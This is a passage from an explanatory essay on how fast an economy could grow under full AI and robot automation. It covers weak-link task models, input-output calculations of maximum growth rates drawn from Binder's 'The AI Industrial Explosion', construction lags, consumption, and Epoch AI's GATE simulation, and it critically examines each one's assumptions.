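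These models use a Cobb-Douglas form for the fixed factor, so its owners' share of income stays at 10% throughout. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, landowners' share would climb towards 100%. People also consume land directly as housing, so a worker whose wage buys the same amount of manufactured goods as before can still become poorer if rents rise. A government could tax land rent and redistribute it without slowing production, because the tax would not reduce the amount of land.

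### Tasks that only people can do

The same mathematics applies to human labour if machines can do almost every task. People then become the scarce input, and the tasks left to them cap output. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, production combines many tasks with an elasticity of 0.5. Firms use machines or people for each task, whichever is cheaper. The ceiling is the one derived above, where c is now the cost share of everything AI does not do. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive AI programmers would raise output by only about 2%. If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output would rise by 50%. With an elasticity of 0.75, automating the same work would more than triple output.

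Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting output funds more research. They choose the parameters to match American history since 1950. Workers improve by 0.5% a year, and machines improve 5 percentage points faster. The automated share of tasks rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. People invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and population grows by 1% a year.

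As a result, growth in output per person rises slowly, from 1.4% a year in 2020 to 1.8% in 2040, 2.4% in 2060 and 4.3% in 2100. Output is 4% above its old trend in 2040, 19% above it in 2060 and about two and a half times the trend in 2100.

Jones and Tonetti run three versions of their model, and the results are almost indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, or if the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

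Weak links explain only part of the slow growth in the simulation. It also carries forward the historical pace of automation, at which machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, the number of remaining tasks would halve in about 40 years, although automation speeds up in the simulation. When Jones and Tonetti add a one-time 25% improvement in research productivity, output in 2040 is 22% above trend instead of 4%. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post critical of the paper, described a still faster scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

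The calibration is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti labelled the January 2026 version, from which these figures come, "very preliminary". To measure automation, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge in which years machines did them. Halving this automation rate cuts the estimated advantage of machines over workers from about 6 percentage points a year to 1.2. In the March version, they lowered their minimum estimate of the advantage from 5 points to 3. Their estimates of how much past productivity growth depended on automation range from all of it, in the January version, to "around half", in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk.

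All of this is consistent with the AK model. When machines do every task in Jones and Tonetti's simulation, the equations reduce to an AK model in which A keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti dispute how soon that happens and how much growth comes before it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to differing views on such bottlenecks.

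### If people still do one task in twenty

Binder's twenty-fold expansion depends on freed workers moving into the one task in twenty that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks constant in their calculations for software and cognitive work, so they don't account for, say, programmers replaced by AI becoming electricians.

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for a one-time rise in output includes the move. If a fraction f of tasks stays human, workers spread evenly over those tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). For one task in twenty, the two assumptions give:

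| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Output gain if workers don't move | Output gain if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 times |
| 0.25 | 2.7 times | 54 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.8 | 160,000 times | 3.2 million times |

Binder doesn't state an elasticity, but his twenty-fold figure is the result for an elasticity of zero, where every product needs human work in fixed proportion. That assumption is more pessimistic than Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.5, at which his argument would allow a 400-fold expansion.

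But Binder's twenty-fold figure holds only if "one task in twenty" means tasks that employ a twentieth of today's workers. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people already do only 19% of all tasks, having left the rest to machines over the past century. If people kept 5% of all tasks, moving all workers from the 19% to that 5% would allow less than a four-fold expansion, or just under two doublings, at an elasticity of zero.

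Growth also depends on which parts of the economy still need human workers. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. The first three could hold back GDP without slowing the production of machines. Electrical work could slow machine production, because new factories need wiring too.

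Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that machines will take over physical tasks last, because handling objects takes far more computation than reasoning. In his example, cognitive and physical work each have a weight of one half and an elasticity of 1. Human physical labour then halves the growth that additional computing brings, but doesn't cap output. Machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work only after 92. But the long delay comes from an inconsistency in the units. Bara cites a world computing capacity of 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but enters it as operations per year. With the usual meaning, machines in his example would take over physical work in about six years.

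Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the US. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates overstate how well one task can replace another, because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise. They put the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 or lower. Economists estimate these elasticities from modest changes in wages and prices, and nobody has observed an economy in which most inputs became a hundred times more abundant while one stayed fixed.

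Binder expects machines to have taken over the last human tasks by the time the economy has grown twenty-fold. If the economy doubles every year, that will take a little over four years. At the average pace since 1950, machines would take over only about 7% of the remaining human tasks in that time, so Binder is assuming that automation will go much faster than it ever has. An AI that could already do 95% of human work might well automate the rest that quickly, but neither his argument nor the weak-link model establishes that it would.

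## The maximum growth rate calculated from national production accounts

The AK model requires an estimate of how much a dollar's worth of capital produces in a year. Dividing today's GDP by today's capital stock gives a misleading answer, because much of that stock consists of shops, hotels and offices, and much of that output consists of services such as haircuts and insurance. An economy devoted to its own expansion would have many more foundries and far fewer restaurants. Calculating its maximum growth rate requires finding the mix of industries that grows fastest, given what each must buy from the others.

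### Von Neumann's model and Leontief's tables

Von Neumann solved the general problem in a 1937 German article, translated into English in 1945 as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. He described an economy as a list of production processes. Each process uses certain quantities of goods at the start of a period and produces other quantities at the end, and doubling all its inputs doubles its output. A machine that lasts several years enters production as an input and comes out as a slightly older machine, along with whatever it made. If the economy's output of every good is at least 1.5 times the amount its processes used, it can grow by half each period. The economy reaches its maximum growth rate with the mix of processes that makes this multiple largest.

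He assumed that the supply of labour could expand without limit as long as workers received the necessities of life, which he counted as inputs like any other. This assumption fits a human workforce poorly because it takes decades to double. It fits full automation much better, with robots as the workers and electricity and spare parts as their necessities.

Von Neumann also proved that, under his assumptions, the maximum growth rate equals the interest rate. If capital can copy itself at 60% a year, nobody will lend it at a lower rate, and a machine that takes thirty years to pay for itself is a bad purchase. Any good the economy produces in excess has a price of zero, and processes that lose money don't run. A good that no other process needs, such as a yacht, doesn't affect the maximum rate, because the fastest-growing mix doesn't include it.

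Leontief's tables supply the data for such a calculation. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the US would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables. The work takes years, so the latest detailed tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

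With both sets of tables, the maximum growth rate g is the solution of

(I − A)x = gBx

The vector x lists the yearly output of every industry, and I is the identity matrix, so Ix equals x. Table A contains the running inputs, such as the dollars of steel that go into a dollar's worth of cars. The left side is what remains of each product after industries use what they need to keep running. Table B contains the capital needs, which are the dollars of each durable good that an industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year. To grow at rate g, the economy must add g times its present capital, Bx, every year. The equation sets the amount remaining of each product equal to the amount growth requires. Worn-out capital must also be replaced, and this replacement can be counted in A or in a separate table.

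When the industries all depend on one another, only one mix with positive output from every industry solves the equation, and its g is the maximum growth rate.

### An economy with two industries

Take an invented economy that produces only machinery and energy.

| Per dollar of yearly output | Machinery industry | Energy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery used up | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Energy used up | 0.3 | 0.2 |
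| Machinery owned as capital | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Energy isn't part of the capital stock here, so the economy should produce only as much of it as the two industries use. If machinery output is m and energy output is e, then e = 0.3m + 0.2e, which gives e = 0.375m, or 3 dollars of energy for every 8 of machinery.

When the machinery industry produces 8 and the energy industry produces 3, they use up 1.6 and 0.3 of machinery, leaving 6.1 for new capital. Existing capital is 0.5 × 8 + 2.5 × 3 = 11.5. The growth rate is 6.1 / 11.5, or 0.53 a year, and output doubles in 1.3 years.

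The economy would grow more slowly with any other mix of output. If the same 11 dollars of output were split evenly between the industries, half the energy would go to waste. That would leave 3.85 of machinery for investment and a capital stock of 16.5, so the economy could sustain growth of only 0.23 a year.

If the capital needed per dollar of energy output doubled to 5 dollars, total capital would rise to 19 and the growth rate would fall to 0.32. If the machinery industry's capital need doubled instead, the rate would fall only to 0.39. Energy's capital need matters more because energy uses two-thirds of the capital in this economy, though it makes up about a quarter of output.

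The maximum growth rate doesn't depend on the price of energy. If that price doubled, most entries in the table would change, but the growth rate would still be 0.53. Tables in dollars can therefore describe a physical process, provided that all buyers pay the same price for the same good.

### Binder's result for the United States

Damon Binder solves this equation for the US economy in the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He trained as a physicist and works at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation. The series consists of forum posts, not peer-reviewed papers, and Binder acknowledges that he wrote the appendices, which contain most of the method, with heavy AI assistance. In May 2026 he revised the first part to use more realistic robot and computing costs, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

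His version of table A covers 398 industries. For table B, he uses official estimates of the buildings and equipment in each industry, divided into about 60 types. He counts replacement in a third table, because equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, while buildings lose only 2% to 4%. He also adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

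The tables show what factories produced in 2017, when most stood idle at night. Binder therefore uses surveys in which factory managers estimate how much more they could produce, and calculates the growth rate for four levels of plant use:

- current operation
- full production, with no idle machines during existing shifts
- emergency operation around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance
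- all 168 hours of the week, with no stops at all

Binder first treats labour as free, then adds the cost of the machines that replace it. He assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and, by working nearly all the time, does the work of about four people. He uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers, because people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. The robot and computing together cost about $11,000 per manual worker replaced, or roughly two months of the $70,000 a year that he assumes a worker costs.

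| Growth rate per year | Current operation | Full production | Emergency operation | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags as well | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time after all these costs | 18 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |

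The third row doubles the capital that mining and oil and gas extraction need, as a rough allowance for poorer deposits and for replacing fossil fuels. Binder's separate calculations for a grid run entirely on nuclear power, or on solar power and batteries, give lower growth rates. He expects a robot economy to operate between the last two columns. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

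The last column is also the most speculative. Construction sites work about 40 hours a week, so running them for all 168 hours means getting roughly four times as much work from the same cranes and excavators. Binder also assumes that machines lose value at the same yearly rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, he calculates, the growth rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points in emergency operation and about 9 points at 168 hours a week.

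The economy that grows at these rates has a very different mix of industries from today's. In Binder's solution, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. So most of the new capital consists of the buildings, machine tools and metalworks that support robot production.

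### Waiting for new capital to start working

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. At today's interest rates this costs little. Binder gives the example of a two-year wait, which adds about 10% to the cost of capital at 5% annual interest. But in an economy growing at a rate of 0.8 a year, output grows five-fold in two years, and the materials in the unfinished factory contribute nothing to that growth.

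The construction lag is the time between committing materials to new capital and that capital starting to produce. In an economy growing at rate g, a lag of τ years multiplies the capital that growth requires by e^(gτ), because the factories opening today consist of materials from an economy that was smaller by that factor. For an economy with a single good that would grow at rate r without a lag,

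g × e^(gτ) = r

If r is 0.79, a lag of six months lowers growth to 0.59, one year to 0.49, and two years to 0.37. The lag slows growth, but it has less effect when growth is slower, so growth never falls to zero.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same correction to the full US tables, with separate lags for structures and for everything else. The growth rates below assume emergency operation and include robot and computing costs, but not any increase in mining costs.

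| Average lag for equipment | Structures: no lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Equipment lags reduce growth about as much as structure lags of the same length, because each group makes up about half of the capital in the fastest-growing mix. When both lags are six months, the full model gives 0.58, almost the same as the result from the one-good formula.

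The average lag is only about half the construction time, because builders pour the foundations at the start of a project but install the last machines just before it opens. Binder's main estimate assumes an average lag of six months for structures, so it allows about a year for construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, while Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The main estimate therefore assumes that builders work somewhat faster than is usual today, but not as fast as Tesla did.

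He later replaced the two lags with a separate one for each industry, which changed the growth rate by less than a tenth. These lags include the time to make a product but exclude the time an order waits before production starts. A large power transformer, for instance, takes about three months to make, although buyers may wait years for delivery. Leaving out the wait makes sense under balanced growth, where the capacity to make transformers keeps pace with orders, but it would be too optimistic for an economy still short of transformer factories.

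Lags limit growth more as capital becomes more productive. With a one-year lag, the formula gives growth of 0.49 when r is 0.79. Making capital ten times as productive, so that r is 7.9, raises growth only to 1.6. At that point, shortening construction raises growth much more than further improving the machines.

### How much people consume

The rates so far assume that people reinvest all output. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey:

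growth after consumption = (r − ρ) / θ

In this formula, r is the maximum growth rate, which is also the return on capital. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much people prefer consumption now to the same amount a year later, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows at rate g, an extra unit next year is worth ρ + θg less than one today. People should save more as long as the return exceeds this, and stop increasing their saving when r = ρ + θg, which rearranges to the formula.

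Binder's results correspond to a discount rate ρ of 0.10 and a θ of 1.5. With these values, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year in emergency operation (a doubling time of 2.2 years) and from 0.95 to 0.57 at 168 hours a week (1.2 years). In emergency operation, people reinvest a little over half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. A discount rate of 10% is high by the standards of economic theory, but Binder points out that people may discount the future heavily if they fear war or another catastrophe.

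The result is sensitive to θ. Binder reports estimates from about 1 to 2, and a 2018 survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. With the same discount rate and a maximum of 0.59, a θ of 1 gives growth of 0.49, and a θ of 2 gives 0.25. The doubling time therefore ranges from 17 months to nearly three years, depending only on people's preferences.

In his August 2026 article, Binder writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That fits a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 a year, which is close to his results before he accounts for mining and construction lags. At a maximum rate of 0.59, the same economy would double about every 28 months.

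The formula describes a single planner, whereas companies and countries compete. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years. Binder expects this competition to keep reinvestment high. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all the output, since people don't need a new car every other day. Another reader answered that factory owners could keep building for their own purposes, such as an arms race. Consumer demand therefore need not limit production, but the maximum rate still describes an economy whose owners want growth above everything else.

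### Costlier robots, and other countries

In one test, Binder raises both the price of a robot body, to $300,000, and the amount of computing per worker tenfold. Growth in emergency operation then falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, before mining costs and lags. At current plant use, it falls from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years.

Binder has since written that a ten-fold increase in these costs wouldn't affect the growth rate significantly, although his own figures show a fall of about 40%. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but the cost of machine labour matters a good deal more than he suggests.

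The increase could be more than ten-fold, since Carlsmith's range for the computing power of a brain spans four orders of magnitude. In Binder's results, the cost of machine labour lengthens the doubling time beyond what it would be with free labour, and the extra time is almost proportional to that cost. If that pattern continued, making both robots and computing a hundred times more expensive would raise the doubling time to seven or eight years. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher could hold back growth strongly, but he expects them not to stay that high for long, because the cost of running AI is falling.

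To check whether the American result is typical, Binder repeats the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This version uses data from around 2018, divides each economy into only 45 industries, and treats labour as free. For 16 of the countries, the maximum growth rate ranges from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and averages 0.54, the same as the American figure. Binder sets aside Ireland (1.14), where multinational companies report profits from production elsewhere, and the United Kingdom (0.92), whose capital data look faulty.

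The US rate calculated from these coarser tables is 11% lower than the 0.61 calculated from the detailed ones, and Binder suspects that the other countries' rates are too low for the same reason. The comparison makes it unlikely that the result depends on something peculiar to American industry. It is weaker evidence for the method, since any error in the equation would affect all 18 countries. China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector, is missing because Binder found no reliable data. He expects its rate to be somewhat higher because Chinese production uses more labour.

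### Why the maximum rate has fallen since 1947

The calculation treats labour as free, so only the need for capital slows growth. A production method that uses many workers and few machines therefore allows faster growth than one that relies more on machines, even though the economy being modelled has no workers.

American industry has moved steadily towards methods that use fewer workers but tie up more machinery. Binder calculated the free-labour rate from US tables going back to 1947 and found that it has more than halved since then. It falls by a similar proportion if he leaves out everything that firms buy only because they employ people. In his illustration, a 1947 steel mill employs fifty workers, while a 2017 mill employs five but ties up far more machinery for each tonne of steel. The newer mill is the better choice when workers are expensive, but the older one might be better if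 machines could do the workers' jobs for a small fraction of the wage.

This is compatible with the finding by Jones and Tonetti that machines have improved faster than workers at any given task. Jones and Tonetti measure how well a machine does a task, while Binder measures how much capital all the tasks need together. Industry has moved many tasks from people to machines over the same period, so capital per unit of output can rise even as machines get better at each task.

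The free-labour figures exaggerate the advantage of the old methods because they leave out the cost of robots, and a mill with fifty workers would need ten times as many robots as one with five. To test whether the old methods are still worthwhile, Binder has to include that cost, as he does when he lets the economy choose its methods afresh.

### Choosing methods for cheap labour

The first calculation keeps the production methods of 2017 and only replaces the workers with machines. Binder then asks how fast the economy could grow if firms chose new methods to suit cheap labour and very high returns on capital, using only existing or past technology. He considers five changes.

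**Offices and other things for people.** Firms pay for offices, payroll departments, staff meals and drivers' cabs only because they employ people. Binder removes office buildings and personnel services entirely and cuts vehicles and industrial buildings by 10%. He trusts this change most, and the principle is hard to dispute, though the 10% is a rough guess.

**Better management.** In a typical manufacturing industry, plants at the 90th percentile of productivity produce about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of this gap, the part that studies link to management, research spending, information technology and workers' education. The effect on growth is modest because some of the improvement only saves labour, which is already cheap.

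**Shorter-lived equipment.** If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billion-fold over a machine's thirty-year life, so the machine is a negligible part of the economy for almost all of that time. It would be better to build something cheaper that wears out sooner, though how much cheaper is uncertain. Binder's more ambitious limits come from Claude's estimates of how far engineers could simplify each type of capital. He states that these estimates are not based on measurements.

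Robots and computing cost about 8% as much as the human labour they replace, so industry would use more of this machine labour and less other equipment. In Binder's model, half of all industries cut their other capital per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking these results too seriously, because they rest on studies of how firms responded to small changes in wages.

**Older recipes.** Instead of relying on such studies, Binder can look at how firms produced things when labour was cheaper. For 97 industries, he finds comparable products in at least some of the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972 and 1987, and he lets a computer choose the best year for each product. The computer can't pick only the best parts of a recipe, so a 1972 aluminium smelter must also use construction and law firms from 1972. All robots and computers come from the 2017 economy, and industries from other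 years must buy them.

The results below assume emergency operation, include robot and computing costs, and use the fastest demonstrated construction times, with no time added for permits.

| Changes to 2017 methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No offices or other things for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus older recipes for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
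| The first four changes together, without older recipes | 1.28 to 1.41 | About 6 months |
| Older recipes for all comparable goods, no offices, better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | About 5 months |

Binder's central estimate of the maximum growth rate is between 1 and 2 a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of four to eight months. With the same preferences as before, the formula for consumption gives growth of about 0.6 to 1.3 a year.

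The second row has the best support, because it combines the most secure of the five changes with goods that Binder can compare in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. The fourth row also includes machinery that he can compare only in inflation-adjusted dollars, and a dollar spent on machine tools bought something different in 1987 than in 2017. That row is also sensitive to small assumptions. Binder allows 90 days to supply timber, reasoning that loggers can cut existing forests. Allowing a year for trees to grow instead changes the results with older recipes by 0.15 to 0.45 a year.

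None of these figures includes the higher mining and energy costs that lowered the earlier estimate from 0.79 to 0.70, because Binder didn't recalculate those costs for the new methods. So the range of 1 to 2 is not directly comparable with the earlier range of 0.59 to 0.95.

### What the production tables leave out

Binder's calculation assumes full automation. In the forum discussion of Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder about the series, a reader remarked that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The tables record what industries bought in a year when people did the work, so they can't show whether machines will be able to do it. If machines could do everything except, say, electrical wiring, the equation would still give the same rate, because it has no row for tasks that only people can do.

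It has no row for land or ore in the ground either, which amounts to setting the resource's exponent v to zero in the growth models with a scarce input. Binder can raise the capital needs of mining by hand to test the effect, but he can't work out from the tables how far to raise them.

Each calculation also assumes that every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, which rules out substituting aluminium for copper, for example. It ignores the savings that usually come with larger volumes and practice. For both reasons, the true rate could be higher than the calculated one.

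Using dollars can make the calculated growth rate inaccurate when a single entry covers very different products. Changes in the general price of a product don't affect the rate, as in the two-industry example. But the "machinery" industry sells both the machine tools that a growing economy would need most and other equipment that it might hardly need. The calculated rate is too high if machine tools take more capital to make than the average product in their category, and too low if they take less.

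The capital data are less detailed than the division into 398 industries. Official statistics value buildings and equipment for only about 70 groups of industries, and Binder assigns each industry the average of its group. A chip factory, among the most expensive kinds of factory in the world, therefore gets the same capital per dollar of output as a plant that assembles other electronics. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought that advanced chips might well be the bottleneck for growth, since their makers would have to double a very complex industry every year. Binder replied that chips require only a small share of total capital and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity early. He added that he might have missed a problem hidden inside a larger category.

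Binder treats the US as a closed economy, so imported goods count as if American factories had made them with American methods. This matters most for electronics and other products that the US largely buys from Asia. The OECD comparison is some evidence that methods don't differ enormously between rich countries, but it doesn't cover China or Taiwan, which make many of these products.

The maximum rate also does not describe the first years after automation. To reach the mix that Binder calculates, the US would need to raise machinery's share of production to about sixteen times its present level, and it would have to build the factories for this with the machine tools it has now.

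## Simulating the build-up from today's economy

American industry makes too few machines and metals to grow at the maximum rate from the start. The economy's first doubling after full automation would therefore take longer than later ones, while it built up the industries that equip the others.

### A small automated sector inside a large economy

Binder first estimates this delay with a simple model. Investors divert a fixed share i of GDP to a fully automated sector, which starts from nothing and reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K grows at the maximum rate g and also receives the diverted goods:

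change in K per year = gK + iY

Here Y is the output of the existing economy, which the model treats as constant. Starting from zero, the sector's capital after t years is

K = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If each dollar of yearly output needs k dollars of capital, the automated sector produces as much as the old economy when K = kY. Setting the two expressions for K equal cancels Y and gives

time to double = (1/g) × ln(1 + kg/i)

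Binder gets about five years for the United States if investors divert 13% of GDP, which is everything the country now spends on structures, equipment and housing. If they divert only 0.1%, he gets about twelve years. A growth rate of 0.6 and a k of 3 give similar results of 4.5 and 12.5 years.

The amount of investment diverted to the sector matters little because the sector's own growth soon outweighs it. A sector that receives 130 times less investment needs seven more doublings to catch up, which take eight years at a growth rate of 0.6 a year. The growth rate matters more. Halving it to 0.3 lengthens the first doubling from 4.5 to 6.9 years at the higher level of investment, and from 12.5 to nearly 23 years at the lower one.

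With 13% diverted, total output first doubles after 4.5 years, then again after another 1.8 years and a third time after another 1.4. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards the 1.2 years that a growth rate of 0.6 implies.

This model is too optimistic about the start. It assumes that money withdrawn from house-building immediately buys machine tools, although the country has few factories that make them. It also holds the old economy constant, but most investment today replaces worn-out capital, so diverting all of it for five years would shrink that economy.

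### Seventy-one industries

Binder therefore also simulates the build-up industry by industry. He uses the 71-industry version of the 2017 production tables because the calculation runs too slowly with 398 industries. With robots and computing included, the coarser tables lower the maximum growth rate in emergency operation from 0.79 to 0.71 a year.

An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much to add. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. The output of each product has to cover industries' inputs, the replacement of worn-out capital, consumption and new capital. The planner can leave a factory idle but can't turn it back into steel. Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels.

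The planner also needs a goal, but over a long enough period the choice of goal hardly affects the plan. This is the turnpike theorem, which Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described in 1958. On a long journey, a driver should take the motorway, even if it lies off the direct route, and leave it only near the destination. Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should first move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, keep it for most of the period, and switch to shoe factories near the end. Binder's planner aims for the largest possible economy with that fastest-growing mix.

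The times below are for energy output, his proxy for the size of the whole economy. They assume that new capital starts working immediately.

| Years until energy output reaches | Twice today's level | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current plant use | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing included, current plant use | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing included, emergency operation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

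Machinery and basic metals double within months, because the economy makes little of them today compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy takes longest to double because it is already a large industry, which leaves the planner less unneeded output to redirect, and because power plants require a lot of capital. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its maximum growth rate. In emergency operation, the third doubling takes 1.1 years, compared with 1.0 at the maximum rate.

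Construction lags and consumption lengthen these times. The next table covers only emergency operation. The reinvestment share includes the replacement of worn-out capital, and consumption never falls below today's level.

| Highest share of output reinvested | First doubling, no lag | First doubling, six-month lag | First doubling, one-year lag | Second doubling, six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
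| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |

With half of output reinvested and a six-month lag, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Binder rounds these figures to four and two years in his August 2026 article.

Reinvesting more than about 70% brings no further gain in the early years, because the makers of machinery and metals can't expand any faster. If there is no lag, energy output doubles in under six years even when people reinvest only 20%, close to the current American share.

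The planner could also scrap buildings and equipment that rapid growth doesn't need. The US has about $50 trillion of fixed capital, but scrapping some of it saves a few months at most, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of the material. Much of this capital is housing, which is no use for building factories, and most of the rest makes things that people still need.

With no limit on reinvestment, consumers' living standards would stand still for nearly four years while energy output quadrupled, and by then almost 90% of output would go into reinvestment. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for that long, so the 50% row is a better guide.

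Even that row assumes a planner who knows the future and never builds the wrong factory, and automated construction that works well from the first day. Early projects would probably take longer. But the economy would probably have started moving towards machinery and automation before machines could do everything, which would shorten the build-up. Binder mentions these last two effects but doesn't estimate them.

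The first years might not feel like abundance to most people. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Factories that now stand partly idle would increase production, and they might hire more people while the boom lasted.

### Epoch AI's simulation of gradual automation

Binder's simulation begins when machines can already do everything, whereas *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, covers the years in which automation is still spreading. In *GATE*, spending on computer chips and on research that makes hardware and software more efficient increases the available computing power. The extra computing power is used to train AI systems that can do more kinds of tasks and to run more copies of them as "digital workers". Their work raises output, part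 of which pays for more chips and research.

A planner again makes the decisions, this time dividing output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. *GATE* sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.6, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the others can raise output. Doubling the stock of ordinary capital in one year costs 50% more than adding the same amount slowly, and the extra cost of fast expansion rises more steeply for chip production. The equations include a natural resource in fixed supply, but the default settings give it no weight.

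Epoch AI reports that growth during automation runs at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. In the default simulation described in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions at once. AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks, and workers can't move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. Growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

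The default simulation also produces growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. In it, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a hundred times what AI companies were spending. Potlogea and Ho think this may mean that the world invests too little, but say they can't explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that the model overestimates either the returns to AI or how easily an economy can redirect its output. Epoch AI warns users that the results depend on the assumptions and are not its forecasts.

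Growth in the model is fast partly because digital workers need no bodies. Epoch AI acknowledges that they can replace people in every task, including physical ones, without robots. The model also has only one kind of output, which the planner can use as food, factories or chips, so the shortage of machine tools that delays Binder's first doubling can't arise. The penalties for fast expansion have a similar effect, however. The model also omits technical progress outside AI, which would make growth even faster.

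GATE is therefore of little use for predicting dates, but its results suggest that growth could speed up well before machines can do everything. Binder's calculation leaves out this possibility.

### Whether the growth models can bear the weight

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay responding to Erdil and Besiroglu, argues that the models make explosive growth almost automatic because the AK model sets the exponent on capital at exactly 1. If the exponent is even slightly lower, growth from accumulation eventually stops.

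That is correct, but "eventually" can be a long time. In the earlier example with a scarce resource, capital could double 46 times with an exponent of 0.95, but fewer than eight times with an exponent of 0.7. The size of the gap between the exponent and 1 therefore matters more than whether there is a gap.

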